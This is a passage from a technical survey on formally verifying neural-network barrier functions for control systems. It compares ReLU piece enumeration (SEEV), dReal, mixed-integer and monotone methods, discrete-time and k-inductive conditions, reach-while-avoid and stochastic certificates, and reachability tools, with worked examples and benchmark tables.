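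Every term on the right is non-negative for every allowed e, which completes the proof. The limit on e also needs a proof, and bound propagation is well suited to this. A larger network may need a polynomial of high degree to keep the error small, and a large error can use up the whole margin.

The third option is to keep the network out of the proof by certifying a polynomial control barrier function and putting a safety filter after the network. None of these options makes it easy to use a neural network for h itself. *Exact Verification of ReLU Neural Control Barrier Functions* points out that sum-of-squares methods do not apply directly to a neural h because its activation functions are not polynomials.

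### ReLU networks and their kinks

A ReLU network divides the state space into polyhedral pieces, and the same neurons are active throughout each piece. On each piece h(x) = w·x + b, so the gradient is the constant vector w. With two state variables, the boundary of C is made of straight segments, and more neurons allow more segments. A system can leave C only through its boundary, so a verifier can skip the pieces that the boundary does not touch.

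At the joints between pieces, h has no gradient. They make up a negligible fraction of the states, but they can still invalidate a proof. *Exact Verification of ReLU Neural Control Barrier Functions* gives this example:

dx₁/dt = x₁ + u,  dx₂/dt = −x₁ + 5x₂,  h(x) = 1 − |x₁| − |x₂|.

The set C is a diamond, and a network with four ReLU neurons computes h exactly. Wherever the gradient exists, the input u changes h at a rate of +u or −u. Since u is unbounded, a large enough input satisfies the derivative condition at those points. But at the top corner, (0, 1), x₂ is rising at a rate of 5, and u acts only on x₁. To satisfy the condition near the corner, u must push x₁ hard to the left when the state is just to the right of it, and hard to the right when the state is just to the left. At the corner, no value of u keeps the state in C. x₂ rises at every state of the diamond with x₂ > 1/5, so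 a system that starts at any of these states will leave the diamond.

The paper's exact condition for a kink requires an input that moves the state into one of the adjoining pieces without lowering h there. For a chosen piece, this gives three kinds of inequality:

- If a neuron is at its kink and the piece treats it as active, its input must not fall.
- If a neuron is at its kink and the piece treats it as inactive, its input must not rise.
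- The piece's own gradient w must satisfy w·(dx/dt) ≥ 0.

At the top of the diamond, the right-hand piece requires dx₁/dt ≥ 0 and −dx₁/dt − 5 ≥ 0, which contradict each other. The left-hand piece fails in the same way, so the verifier correctly rejects h.

Bound propagation can also catch this error if it allows every slope from 0 to 1 for a neuron at its kink. One of the resulting gradients is (0, −1), for which u has no effect and h falls at a rate of 5. A method that checked only the gradients of the adjoining pieces, and chose a new input for each, would accept the diamond.

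### Listing the pieces along the boundary

Applying the exact condition requires finding every piece that the boundary crosses. The 2023 method covers the state space with a grid and uses certified bounds on h to discard cells that the boundary cannot pass through. In each remaining cell, it uses interval arithmetic to find the neurons that could be either active or inactive, and lists every combination of their states. It then uses linear programming to test whether the piece for each combination exists and meets the boundary. It also lists the places where pieces meet.

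That leaves one optimization problem for each piece and one for each place where pieces meet. Because w is constant, only the dynamics can be nonlinear. If they are linear and the input has no limits, the check on a piece is a linear program.

The largest networks in the paper's tests had one hidden layer of 1,024 neurons or two of 512. On Darboux, a polynomial benchmark with two states, certification took 108 seconds for the first and 620 seconds for the second. For a six-state system in which one spacecraft approaches another, a network with hidden layers of 32 neurons had 207,405 pieces on the boundary, and certification took almost four hours.

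*SEEV*, published in 2024 by a team including two of the same researchers, replaces the grid with a search from piece to piece. It draws a line from a safe state to an unsafe one and finds a piece where the line crosses the boundary. It then finds the neighbouring pieces by switching one neuron at a time between active and inactive. Linear programs identify which of these the boundary also crosses, and the search repeats from each new piece until it finds no more. It therefore never lists combinations of active and inactive neurons that only look possible in interval arithmetic. For each piece and each joint, the program tries simple sufficient conditions before it solves the full problem.

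| System | States | Hidden layers | Pieces on the boundary | 2023 method | *SEEV* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darboux | 2 | 2 of 512 | 15 | 631 s | 3.3 s |
| Aircraft avoiding an obstacle | 3 | 1 of 128 | 5,778 | 207 s | 20.6 s |
| Spacecraft rendezvous | 6 | 4 of 8 | 4,918 | 299 s | 60.1 s |
| High-order benchmark | 8 | 4 of 16 | 3,984 | over 3 h | 22.4 s |

The grid's weakness is clearest in the eight-state result, because the older method has to cover all eight dimensions with a grid before it can check the pieces. Even for the Darboux network, which has only 15 pieces on its boundary, finding them with a grid took over ten minutes.

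*SEEV* also trains networks to have fewer pieces by adding a penalty when neighboring training states near the boundary have different sets of active neurons. Whether a neuron is active is a yes-or-no property with no useful gradient for training, so the penalty uses a smooth approximation. For one spacecraft network, the strongest penalty reduced the number of pieces from 6,371 to 627, and the certified set covered as much of the safe region as before. A wider network, with two layers of 16 neurons, had too many pieces to verify without the penalty and 13,930 pieces with the strongest penalty.

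The search follows only one connected part of the boundary and misses any others. If C surrounds an obstacle, the outer boundary and the edge of the hole are separate, so the program must start a new search on each.

### A simpler exact condition

Checking the places where pieces meet takes a lot of computation because m pieces that share a point have 2^m − 1 possible combinations. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (Ren, Xue and colleagues, 2025) proved that a fixed closed loop does not need these checks. Under some technical conditions on h, C is forward invariant exactly when w·(dx/dt) ≥ 0 at every boundary state of every piece that contributes a full-sized part of the boundary.

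The theorem works because the velocity of a fixed closed loop changes continuously from state to state. For the diamond, a continuous controller would have to make dx₁/dt at most about −5 just to the right of the top corner and at least about 5 just to the left. No continuous controller can do both, so the check fails on one of the two pieces without any special treatment of the corner. The theorem does not cover control barrier functions, where the input may differ between pieces, so the 2023 conditions are still necessary for them.

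Ren and colleagues also found a weakness in the 2023 method. With nonlinear dynamics, the optimization problem for each piece may have several local minima. If the solver stops at one that isn't the global minimum, it can miss a violation, and the method then accepts an invalid certificate even though the condition being checked is exact. Ren and colleagues use the optimizer only to search for violations, and they use the general-purpose solver dReal to prove that a nonlinear system has none. *SEEV* also relies on dReal for its formal guarantee.

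In tests on 24 certificates with two to six states, the new method verified or falsified all 24, while the 2023 method verified five. Running times rose steeply with the number of states. Checking a network with one layer of 32 neurons took 4 seconds with two states and 88 seconds with four, while checking one with only 20 neurons took five and a half hours with six states. Ren and colleagues did not compare their method with *SEEV*, so nobody has shown which is faster on a fixed closed loop. For control barrier functions, *SEEV* has replaced the 2023 method.

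### Smooth networks and dReal

A network with tanh or sigmoid activations has a gradient everywhere, so it needs no special conditions at kinks, but it also has no linear pieces for a verifier to list. *SEEV* describes exact verification of such networks as an open problem. The alternatives to bound propagation are general-purpose solvers.

An SMT solver checks whether any values of the variables satisfy a formula. For a barrier function, the formula describes a counterexample, which is a point x where h(x) ≥ 0 and F(x) < 0. If the solver returns "unsat", no counterexample exists. Some solvers, such as Z3, handle polynomials exactly but slowly. On Darboux, Z3 did not finish within three hours even for a ReLU network with 20 neurons in one layer.

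dReal also handles sines, exponentials and tanh. It encloses each quantity in an interval, cuts away values that violate a constraint, and splits the box when it can cut no more. Its answers are "unsat", which is a proof, and "δ-sat", which means that some state satisfies the formula after every inequality is relaxed by a small tolerance δ. Such a state may not be a real counterexample.

The relaxed formula is satisfiable if some state has h ≥ −δ and F < δ, where δ is the tolerance. If the certificate's margin is larger than δ, no such state exists, and dReal must return "unsat". The earlier certificate h = 2.2201 − x² had a margin of 0.010, so dReal would prove it with δ = 0.001 but might return "δ-sat" with δ = 0.02. With h = 2.25 − x², the margin is zero, so dReal may return either result for any δ. Unlike plain branch and bound, it is guaranteed to stop.

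dReal's intervals have the same weakness as interval arithmetic, which matters more in larger networks. On Darboux, dReal took 0.36 seconds for a ReLU network with 20 neurons and 1.27 seconds for one with 32, but it did not finish within three hours for one with 64.

dReal also needs an explicit formula for the controller, and that can change the answer. *Exact Verification of ReLU Neural Control Barrier Functions* describes an aircraft whose barrier function failed dReal's check with a standard controller. At the counterexample, h was 0.0033 and falling at a rate of 1.30. With no steering at all it would have risen at 0.0095. The controller was at fault, and the same function passed as a control barrier function.

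### Mixed-integer encodings

A mixed-integer program is an optimization problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. It can describe a ReLU neuron exactly. If the input z lies between l and u, with l < 0 < u, the output y satisfies

y ≥ 0,  y ≥ z,  y ≤ u·a,  y ≤ z − l(1 − a),

where a is 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if it is inactive. The solver first lets a take any value from 0 to 1, which gives a bound, and then fixes such variables one at a time. This resembles the neuron splitting of the previous section and has the same worst case.

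The constraints must be linear, so nonlinear dynamics, their products with the gradient, and smooth activations all need linear or piecewise linear bounds. With these bounds the result is no longer exact, even though the verifier still does the computation needed to treat the neurons exactly. Vertovec and colleagues report that both SMT and mixed-integer methods scale poorly with network size.

Smooth networks suit safe sets with curved boundaries, which a ReLU network must approximate with many flat pieces. Vertovec and colleagues chose tanh because it consistently gave them the largest certified sets. The 2023 paper used ReLU partly because ReLU networks trained faster.

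### Monotone barrier functions

All the methods so far need a lot of computation when there are many state variables. For discrete-time systems, *Counterexample-Guided Synthesis of Robust Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2025) reports that its verification time grows exponentially with the number of states. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour, 2026) avoids this growth for systems with a special structure.

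A discrete-time system is monotone if raising a state variable or an input never lowers any state variable at the next step. One example is a road traffic model in which adding cars to one stretch of road never reduces the number on another. The unsafe set must also be upper closed, which means that raising a variable never turns an unsafe state into a safe one. A limit such as "no stretch may hold more than 40 cars" gives an unsafe set with this property.

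For such systems, Alavi and colleagues prove that a system is safe exactly when it has a monotone certificate. In the sign convention used here, this is a function h that never increases when a state variable increases. The proof uses the set of all states that a safe system can reach, together with every state below them. The system cannot leave this set because it is monotone, and the set contains no unsafe state because the unsafe set is upper closed. A function that is positive on the set and negative elsewhere is therefore a monotone certificate. Requiring certificates to be monotone thus excludes no safe system, but the result does not guarantee that training will find a certificate.

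A monotone h makes verification simple. Divide the state space into boxes, each with a lowest corner and a highest corner. For a system with a fixed controller and no disturbance, the checks are:

- h ≥ 0 at the highest corner of every box that covers initial states;
- h < 0 at the lowest corner of every box that covers unsafe states;
- for every box, if h ≥ 0 at the lowest corner, then h ≥ 0 at the state that follows the highest corner.

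The last check covers the whole box. If x is in the box and h(x) ≥ 0, then h is also non-negative at the lowest corner and therefore, by the check, at the successor of the highest corner. The successor of x lies below that state, and h is at least as large at the lower state, so h is non-negative there too. The check needs no bounds on the network, and a simulator can supply the successors.

The neural network has non-negative weights and combines its branches with maxima and minima, so it is monotone for any values of those weights. Alavi and colleagues used it to certify a system of 13,659 coupled oscillators, laid out like a European power grid, in 787 seconds on a laptop. Training used 13,666 samples. The two general methods they compared it with either did not converge within 12 hours or ran out of memory.

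### How restrictive are the premises?

The balancing pendulum does not meet these conditions. Its angle has a limit on both sides, so its unsafe set is not upper closed. The finite checks also require a monotone controller, one whose control input never decreases as the state increases, but a controller that balances a pendulum must do the opposite and push left when the pendulum leans right. Most feedback that pushes a machine back toward a target also breaks this requirement.

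The oscillator benchmark is also much easier than its size suggests. Each oscillator has its own control input and a single state, its phase, with no inertia. The coupling pulls neighbouring phases together, so with every input at zero, the highest phase never rises. Since all phases start below π/16, they never reach the limit of π/8. This short argument works for any number of oscillators. The benchmark result shows that training and checking can handle thousands of variables, but a power grid with rotating generators would be a harder problem.

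The number of boxes also matters. Alavi and colleagues prove that the number of simulator queries grows at most linearly with dimension, assuming that the number of boxes does not depend on dimension. This assumption does not hold in their own benchmarks. If any one variable can make the state unsafe by exceeding its limit, each variable needs its own box, because a box that covered two such cases would have a safe state as its lowest corner. The number of boxes then grows linearly with dimension, which is still manageable.

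Dividing the state space finely can require far more computation. For a traffic model with only two states, the one-step check needed 103,000 boxes. Four boxes were enough when the certificate used a longer history, in which h may be negative at the next step only if it was negative at one of the previous 100 steps. A longer history requires more simulation, though, and the 1,000-state traffic model used a history of 50,000 steps.

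Alavi and colleagues argue that assuming monotonicity loses little generality, because any system can be embedded in a larger monotone one. The standard embedding follows the highest and lowest corners of a box that contains the state, and this can lose too much information. Suppose each step rotates a two-variable state by 45 degrees and shrinks it by 10%. Every trajectory converges to zero, but the smallest upright box around a rotated square is √2 times as wide as the square. The embedded box therefore grows by 27% per step, and the embedding cannot prove that any such box is safe forever.

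Other restricted forms also make the check easier. *StochasticBarrier.jl* (2026), a toolbox for systems with random disturbances, offers both sum-of-squares polynomials and barrier functions that are constant on each cell of a grid. Linear programming can find these constants. Small enough cells can follow any shape, but the number of cells grows exponentially with dimension.

### A larger certified set or a cheaper proof?

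A larger network can represent every set that a smaller one can, and more, but a larger ReLU network also creates more pieces to check. A single layer of M ReLU neurons divides an n-dimensional space into roughly Mⁿ pieces, up to a constant factor, and the boundary of C crosses about Mⁿ⁻¹ of them. The 2023 results fit this estimate fairly well. Using 16 times as many neurons gave 12 times as many boundary pieces with two states, and using four times as many gave 13 times as many with three states.

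A deeper network can take longer to verify than a shallower one with a similar number of pieces. For the aircraft, one layer of 96 neurons gave 3,943 pieces and took 65 seconds, while two layers of 48 gave 3,754 pieces and took 3,207 seconds. Nearly all the extra time went into listing the pieces, probably because interval arithmetic gives looser bounds with each layer and leaves more false candidates. The search in *SEEV* avoids this slowdown.

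Whether the extra neurons enlarge the certified set is a separate matter. *SEEV* reports the share of the aircraft's safe region that each network covered, with and without the strongest penalty on pieces:

| Hidden layers | Pieces | Coverage | Pieces with penalty | Coverage with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 8 | 26 | 89.5% | 13 | 90.0% |
| 2 of 16 | 116 | 83.7% | 98 | 88.3% |
| 4 of 8 | 40 | 91.9% | 13 | 86.1% |
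| 4 of 16 | 156 | 87.8% | 64 | 91.1% |

Without the penalty, doubling the width roughly quadrupled the number of pieces and reduced the coverage. Doubling the depth added fewer pieces and raised the coverage by two to four percentage points. The wider networks could have represented the better sets, so training must have limited the coverage. The penalty improved coverage in three of the four cases and lowered it by almost six points in the fourth. These results come from small networks on one system and may not hold elsewhere, but they give no reason to start with a large network.

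Several simple functions can sometimes replace one complicated function. If h₁ and h₂ are both valid barrier functions, their maximum certifies every state that either of them certifies, because a system that starts in one of the two certified sets can stay in that set. The two functions can therefore be verified separately. Their minimum certifies the overlap of the two sets, but this is harder to verify for a control barrier function because a single input must satisfy both conditions where both functions are zero. *Synthesizing Min-Max Control Barrier Functions For Switched Affine Systems* (2025) uses both operations to build larger certified sets from simple functions, for systems that switch between several linear modes.

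## Which condition the certificate must satisfy

After choosing the form of h, the designer must choose which inequality it has to satisfy. Some inequalities prove only that the system stays safe, while others also prove that it reaches a goal or quantify the probability of an accident. They also differ in how many states the verifier must cover and how long an expression it must bound over those states.

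### The whole set or only its boundary

In continuous time, a trajectory must pass through the boundary of C, where h = 0, to leave C. So it seems enough to check the boundary, where αh vanishes and the derivative condition becomes dh/dt ≥ 0. Mitio Nagumo proved the underlying theorem in a 1942 paper in German, which Menner and Lavretsky (2024) translated as *Translation of Nagumo's Foundational Work on Barrier Functions*. *Characterizing Safety* (2019) gives a version for locally Lipschitz dynamics, meaning that the velocities at two nearby states differ by at most a constant times the distance between the states. Under this assumption, a closed set is forward invariant exactly when the velocity never points out of it.

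Nagumo's theorem is about a set, but a verifier checks a condition on h, and that condition can hold even when the system leaves the set if the gradient of h is zero on the boundary. For example, if dx/dt = 1 and h(x) = −x³, the certified set C is x ≤ 0, and its only boundary point is x = 0. The boundary condition holds there because the gradient of h is zero, which makes dh/dt = −3x² = 0. But the velocity points out of C, so the system leaves it.

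Either repair described earlier rules out this h. One requires a gradient that does not vanish on the boundary, which *Sufficient conditions for forward invariance and contractivity in hybrid inclusions* (2019) also requires, and the other requires the strict inequality dh/dt > 0. The condition on the whole of C rules out h without either repair. It requires −3x² − αx³ ≥ 0, but the left side equals −x²(3 + αx), which, for every choice of α, is negative when x is between −3/α and 0.

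The whole-set condition is more robust because it guarantees h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−αt) > 0 for any trajectory that starts with h > 0. Such a trajectory never reaches the boundary, so the gradient there doesn't matter. The extra assumption is needed only for trajectories that start at h = 0. In the earlier counterexample, h = −x², every trajectory that starts in the set h ≥ 0 starts at h = 0.

The Lipschitz assumption matters too. With dx/dt = √|x| and h(x) = −x, the gradient of h is −1 everywhere and the velocity at the boundary point x = 0 is zero, so the boundary condition holds. But a system that starts at −1 reaches zero after two seconds and can then leave the safe set along x = t²/4, with t measured from the moment it leaves. The whole-set condition again correctly fails close to the boundary. Networks with ReLU or tanh activations are Lipschitz, so the problem arises only if some other part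 of the closed loop has a jump or an infinite slope.

Zhang and colleagues state the boundary condition with a non-strict inequality and no requirement on the gradient, so −x³ is a counterexample to their lemma as printed. Their algorithm avoids this problem because it checks whole grid cells around the boundary. For −x³, dh/dt falls to −0.03 on the cell from −0.1 to 0.1, so the function fails the check. In general, if dh/dt ≥ 0 throughout a band that covers both sides of the boundary, h cannot fall from zero to a negative value.

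Checking the condition only on the boundary is attractive because the boundary has one dimension fewer than C. This often reduces the work by less than the difference in dimension suggests, because αh is large deep inside C and a verifier can cover the interior with large boxes. In the nineteen-box example, the non-strict boundary query takes 11 boxes with the same arithmetic.

A boundary check also does not supply a value for α, which a safety filter needs. If C is bounded and dh/dt is strictly positive on its boundary, the check does guarantee that some α satisfies the whole-set condition. By continuity, dh/dt stays positive in a thin layer inside the boundary. In the rest of C, h has a positive minimum and dh/dt has a finite lower limit, so the condition holds there for a large enough α.

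### The two effects of α

In the system dx/dt = 0.8x − x³ with h(x) = 1 − x², states near zero drift outward and settle at x = ±0.89, so h decreases from almost 1 to 0.2. C is safe because dh/dt = 0.4 at both of its boundary points, but the whole-set condition with α = 0 fails because h decreases inside C. The table shows the derivative expression F = dh/dt + αh for several values of α.

| α | Lowest value of F in C | Where F first turns negative outside C |
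|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.05 | never |
| 1 | 0.155 | never |
| 5 | 0.4 | x = 1.085 |
| 10 | 0.4 | x = 1.026 |
| 50 | 0.4 | x = 1.004 |

A larger α relaxes the condition inside C but tightens it outside. In this example, any α above about 0.61 is enough inside C. The tightening matters for boxes that straddle the boundary. A box that starts at x = 1 must end before 1.026 with α = 10, and before 1.004 with α = 50.

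For large α, the permitted box width shrinks roughly as 1/α. With six state variables, the boundary is five-dimensional, so a tenfold increase in α can multiply the number of boxes along it by 100,000. Verification therefore takes the least computation when α is just large enough to give a comfortable margin inside C. An engineer may still want a larger α, because it lets a safety filter intervene later.

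When a verifier checks only boundary cells, a larger α makes the test harder to pass, and Zhang and colleagues found that verified rates fell as α increased. They therefore describe a larger α as a stricter safety margin, although in a filter a larger α is more permissive. In their test, α = 0 is enough for invariance, but a positive α also makes h rise on the outer side of the boundary, which helps bring back a system that crosses it between control updates.

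### Discrete time

For a discrete-time system, write x⁺ for the next state, f(x, π(x)). The usual condition is

h(x⁺) ≥ (1 − α)h(x), with 0 < α ≤ 1.

After t steps, h is at least (1 − α)^t times its initial value, so it never becomes negative. At α = 1 the condition only requires the next state to lie in C, which is the definition of forward invariance. An α above 1 would allow a negative h at the next step.

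*Unifying Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Verification of DNN-Controlled Systems* (2024) imposes the inequality h(x⁺) ≥ (1 − α)h(x) at every state. With α = 1, this would force every unsafe state to enter C in a single step. As in continuous time, requiring the inequality only where h(x) ≥ 0 avoids the problem. The verifier then checks that every state satisfies h(x) < 0 or h(x⁺) ≥ (1 − α)h(x).

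Since this condition contains no gradient, the kinks of a ReLU network do no harm. In exchange, the verifier must bound h composed with the dynamics and the controller, and the values of h at the present and next states nearly cancel. If the clock ticks every τ seconds, then h(x⁺) is about h(x) + τ·dh/dt. Replacing α by ατ in the discrete condition gives

h(x⁺) − (1 − ατ)h(x) ≈ τ(dh/dt + αh).

The discrete-time margin is thus about τ times the continuous-time margin. With a tick τ of 0.05 seconds, a margin of 0.1 shrinks to 0.005, so the bounds on the difference must be correspondingly tight.

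Checking only the boundary of the safe set C, a shortcut from continuous time, is not enough in discrete time because the state jumps. Let x⁺ = 3x − 3x³ and h(x) = 1 − x², so C = [−1, 1]. Both boundary points go to 0, where h is at its maximum, so the boundary check passes. But x = 0.6 goes to 1.152, outside C. If no step moves the state by more than a distance d, it is enough to check the states of C within d of the boundary. With a short time step this layer is thin, but it still has as many dimensions as C.

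The other shortcut is checking that h is negative on the faces of the box D, since a step can jump over a face without touching it. For stability certificates, Li and colleagues therefore require the next state itself to lie in the box. The corresponding barrier query is

h(x) < 0 or (h(x⁺) ≥ (1 − α)h(x) and x⁺ lies in D).

If the input is still free, the vertex method can fail because it relies on an expression that is linear in u, and h(x⁺) generally isn't, even when the dynamics are. For example, suppose x⁺ = x + u with u between −1 and 1, h(x) = 1 − x² and α = 0.5. At x = 0, the next value of h must be at least 0.5. Both extreme inputs give 0, but u = 0 gives 1, so a verifier that tries only the extremes would wrongly reject this state.

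### A good barrier function with a poor controller

With a controller that applies no torque, the derivative expression for the pendulum's elliptical certificate is −0.31 at θ = 0.3 and ω = 0.2, with α = 1. The fixed-controller query therefore returns "falsified". The control barrier function query passes at the same state, because full braking raises the expression to 0.39. As with the aircraft in the previous section, the failure does not come from a flaw in h.

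After finding a counterexample, the engineer needs to compute the largest value of the expression there over the admissible inputs to decide which network to retrain. If this value is non-negative, a better controller could satisfy the condition at that point. If it is negative, no controller can, and h or α has to change.

The opposite mistake is more dangerous, because the control barrier function query can return "verified" even when the network is this idle controller, which lets the pendulum fall over unless a safety filter corrects it. A network that passes the fixed-controller query can run without a filter.

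Alavi and colleagues call a system safely controllable if some sequence of inputs keeps it safe, and robustly safe if every sequence does. Robust safety is the right requirement when the input is a disturbance, such as wind or friction. If the dynamics are linear in the disturbance, the verifier takes a minimum over the disturbance's values instead of a maximum.

### Leaving C for a few steps

A discrete-time system can be safe even though it sometimes steps outside C. Wooding, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study certificates that allow this in *k-Inductive Neural Barrier Certificates for Unknown Nonlinear Dynamics*. For a chosen number of steps k and a tolerance ε > 0, they require:

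- h(x) ≥ 0 at every initial state;
- h(x) < −(k − 1)ε at every unsafe state;
- h falls by at most ε in one step from any state where h(x) ≥ −(k − 1)ε;
- k steps after any state of C, h is at least as large as it was at that state.

C no longer has to be forward invariant. A system that starts in C is back in C every k steps. In between, the value of the barrier function can drop by at most ε per step for at most k − 1 steps, which is not enough to reach an unsafe state.

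For example, take the earlier system that rotates its state by 45 degrees and shrinks it by 10% at each step, and let h(x) = 1 − max(|x₁|, |x₂|), so that C is a square. The corner (1, 1) moves to (0, 1.27), outside C, and no α makes the ordinary condition hold. After two steps, however, the square has turned by 90 degrees and is 19% smaller, so h has not fallen. The certificate works with k = 2 and ε = 0.28, provided that every unsafe state has a coordinate beyond ±1.28. (For k = 2, Wooding and colleagues note that the one-step limit is only needed inside C.)

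A circle would have passed the ordinary test for this system. More generally, Alavi and colleagues cite a standard theorem that a safe system has a certificate for every k, including k = 1. Allowing a larger k can make a suitable h easier to find, but it does not make more systems provable in principle. It also makes the check longer, because the expression for the state after k steps contains k copies of the dynamics and of any neural controller.

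In their main experiment, Wooding and colleagues trained an h with four hidden neurons for a system with two states, using k = 2 and ε = 0.1. The solver dReal found a counterexample to the first candidate. They retrained h with 20 extra points near the counterexample, and dReal then found none. The retrained h failed the k = 1 test near the state (0.639, −2), and they conclude that only the k-inductive conditions could validate it.

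That comparison is weaker evidence for k-induction than it appears, because the k = 1 test requires that h never decrease inside C, which corresponds to α = 0. With the paper's rounded coefficients, h falls at that state from about 0.201 to 0.198, which an ordinary certificate with α = 0.02 would allow. Wooding and colleagues did not test a positive α, so their function may not need k-induction.

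The experiment also shows why the next state must stay in the box. The conditions cover states between −2 and 2 in each variable, and the theory assumes that the system never leaves this box. But from the initial state (1.5, −1), the first variable exceeds 2 within a dozen steps. The solver's query doesn't require the next state to stay in the box, so the certificate proves safety only until the system leaves it.

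### Proving that the system also arrives

A spacecraft that never moves is safe but never docks. Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*, verify reach-while-avoid certificates, which prove that a system reaches a goal and meets no unsafe state on the way. In the sign convention used here, h must be non-negative at initial states and negative at unsafe ones, and at every state of C outside the goal it must satisfy

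h(x⁺) ≥ h(x) + ε, for some ε > 0.

Since h is bounded above, it cannot keep rising by ε forever, so the system must reach the goal. The inequality is much stricter than an ordinary barrier condition because h must rise everywhere in C outside the goal. It does not constrain the system after it reaches the goal, which suits a docking manoeuvre.

The guarantee is also weak about time, because the certificate proves that the spacecraft will dock eventually but gives no useful deadline. Mandal and colleagues use ε = 10⁻⁷, so the certificate allows up to ten million steps for each unit by which h can rise. In their simulations, most of the networks that docked reliably took between 50 and 60 steps on average.

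Mandal and colleagues' test case is a 12-kilogram spacecraft that moves in a plane toward another one, with a thrust of at most 1 newton in each direction. Its speed must stay below a limit that falls as it approaches. They simulated 4,000 runs per network and found that docking was easier to learn than obeying the speed limit. A controller with two hidden layers of 32 neurons always docked but obeyed the limit in only 5% of runs. One with two layers of 64 obeyed it in every run, and one with two layers of 200 obeyed it in 92%. Verifying the docking directly would mean chaining at least 50 copies of the controller, one for each step, which they expected to be too much for current verifiers.

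The proofs used a controller with two layers of 20 neurons and a certificate with two layers of 30, both with ReLU activations. Each task had five trials, and each trial alternated between training and verification for up to 12 hours. The plain form of the certificate succeeded in only one trial, on the smallest starting region.

Two changes helped. The first is a filter (unrelated to a safety filter) that assigns fixed values of h to goal and unsafe states, so the network has to learn h only for the other states. The condition at unsafe states then holds by construction, but the verifier must still show that no step from C leads to an unsafe state.

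The second is to build the proof in stages. The first controller brings the spacecraft to the dock from a small region. The next one starts from a larger region and only has to reach the set the first certificate covers, where the first controller takes over. The table gives the fastest total time for several starting squares, all with the filter.

| Starting square | Stages | Fastest total time | Successful trials in the last stage |
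|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m wide | 1 | 4,199 s | 5 of 5 |
| 6 m wide | 1 | 3,650 s | 2 of 5 |
| 8 m wide | 2 | 5,802 s | 5 of 5 |
| 14 m wide | 3 | 9,158 s | 5 of 5 |
| 22 m wide | 5 | 20,641 s | 5 of 5 |

No single-stage trial succeeded for the 8-metre square. The five-stage proof for the 22-metre square took 5.7 hours, counting only the fastest trial at each stage and excluding, for example, the three trials that failed at the 6-metre stage. Someone also has to choose the intermediate regions, and Mandal and colleagues leave a general method for this to future work.

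### When the disturbance is random

If random noise acts on a system and has no upper limit, no controller can rule out an accident. A certificate can still bound its probability. Kong, Escobar and colleagues (2026), in *Training with Hard Constraints*, treat systems of the form

dx = f(x, π(x)) dt + g(x) dw,

where w is Brownian motion, a continuous random jitter, and g sets its strength. It is convenient to write V = 1 − h. The function V must be non-negative everywhere, at most 1 at initial states and at least β at unsafe ones. Outside the goal and the unsafe states, its expected value must fall. For a single state variable this means

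V′(x)·f + ½g²·V″(x) < 0.

V starts at 1 or less and does not rise on average, so its average stays at or below 1. If the system reached an unsafe state with probability p, that average would be at least pβ, so p is at most 1/β. The system therefore reaches the goal first with probability at least 1 − 1/β.

The size of this bound depends heavily on V. One example is the system dx = −x dt + 0.2 dw, with initial states within 0.5 of zero, unsafe states at distance 1.5 or more, and a goal of radius 0.25. The function V = 4x² meets the conditions with β = 9 and proves that the success probability is at least 8/9, or about 89%. The function V = exp(12.5(x² − 0.25)) also meets them, with β = e²⁵, and proves that the failure probability is below 2 × 10⁻¹¹. A low certified probability may therefore result from a poor choice of V rather than a dangerous system.

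The proof again covers the system only until it reaches the goal. If the system ran forever, noise would eventually push it past any fixed limit, so its probability of staying safe would be zero.

The second derivative makes the check harder, and Kong and colleagues point out that ReLU networks are not smooth enough for it. They use smooth networks instead. For systems with up to five state variables, they divide the state space into cells and get full guarantees. For systems with up to ten, they sample states, which shows with high confidence that the conditions hold on all but a small part of the state space. This result is weaker because the probability bound is valid only if the conditions hold everywhere.

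### Reachability over a limited time

None of these certificates requires following trajectories, whereas reachability analysis follows them up to a fixed horizon. *Compositional Inductive Invariant Based Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2023) draws the same contrast between reachability analysis and its own method, which uses an invariant set.

*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of an annual competition that tests those tools. Four of them took part in 2026, on the same 12 benchmarks as the year before. The time horizons range from 0.4 to 40 seconds, and many of the starting sets are small. The pendulum, for example, starts with an angle between 1 and 1.175 radians and a velocity between 0 and 0.2, and the tools must prove that the angle stays between 0 and 1 from 0.5 to 1 second after the start.

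One of the tools, CORA, verified 14 of 23 tasks, showed that seven specifications were false, and left two undecided. It verified one of the 14, a cart balancing a pole, only with a smaller starting set. CORA also verified a quadrotor over five seconds, using 33 seconds of computation. The quadrotor has twelve state variables, while the largest system in the *SEEV* results above has eight. Reachability analysis can handle more variables because it only has to cover the states the system visits from a small starting set, while a barrier function must satisfy its condition at every state of C, or at least along the boundary.

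The weakness appears over longer periods. In the spacecraft docking benchmark, one of 12, the spacecraft starts 70 to 106 metres away along each axis and the horizon is 40 seconds. The spacecraft behaved well in simulation, but CORA could not decide the task because its enclosure grew too fast. The staged certificates of Mandal and colleagues have no time limit, but they cover starting positions at most 11 metres away along each axis. The controllers also differ, so these results do not compare the methods directly.

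A finite computation can sometimes prove safety for all time. If the enclosure after K steps fits inside the starting set, and no earlier enclosure touches an unsafe state, the same argument applies to every later block of K steps. This requires tight enclosures. In the rotation example, two exact steps bring the square back inside itself, but a tool that uses an upright box to enclose the result of each step produces ever larger boxes, which never fit inside the starting set. The method also requires a system that returns to its starting set, which a docking spacecraft does not do.

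## Training barrier functions that can be verified

How long a proof takes depends on the network as well as the verifier. Two barrier functions can certify the same set, yet one may take seconds to verify and the other days. Since the weights come from training, researchers have looked for training methods that produce networks a verifier can check in a practical amount of time.

### Why passing every sample is not enough

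Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how badly the network violates the requirements. A loss computed only at sampled states can reach zero even if the barrier function violates the requirements between them. Wang and colleagues trained a network with 36 tanh neurons as a pendulum's barrier function, using 200 epochs (passes through the data) on a fixed set of 100,000 states. Testing it on a denser set of states revealed regions where it violated the derivative condition. An existing method with no verification step did better after training on a million states, but its barrier function still violated the condition at about 13 points of a million-point test grid.

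A network with no violations may still have too small a margin. A simple loss such as max(0, −F(x)), where F is the derivative expression, is zero once F(x) reaches zero, so training does not push F(x) any higher. With a small margin, the verifier must split the region into many more pieces.

The bounds can also be loose for reasons that no sample reveals. Compare two ways of computing the same function for x between −1 and 1:

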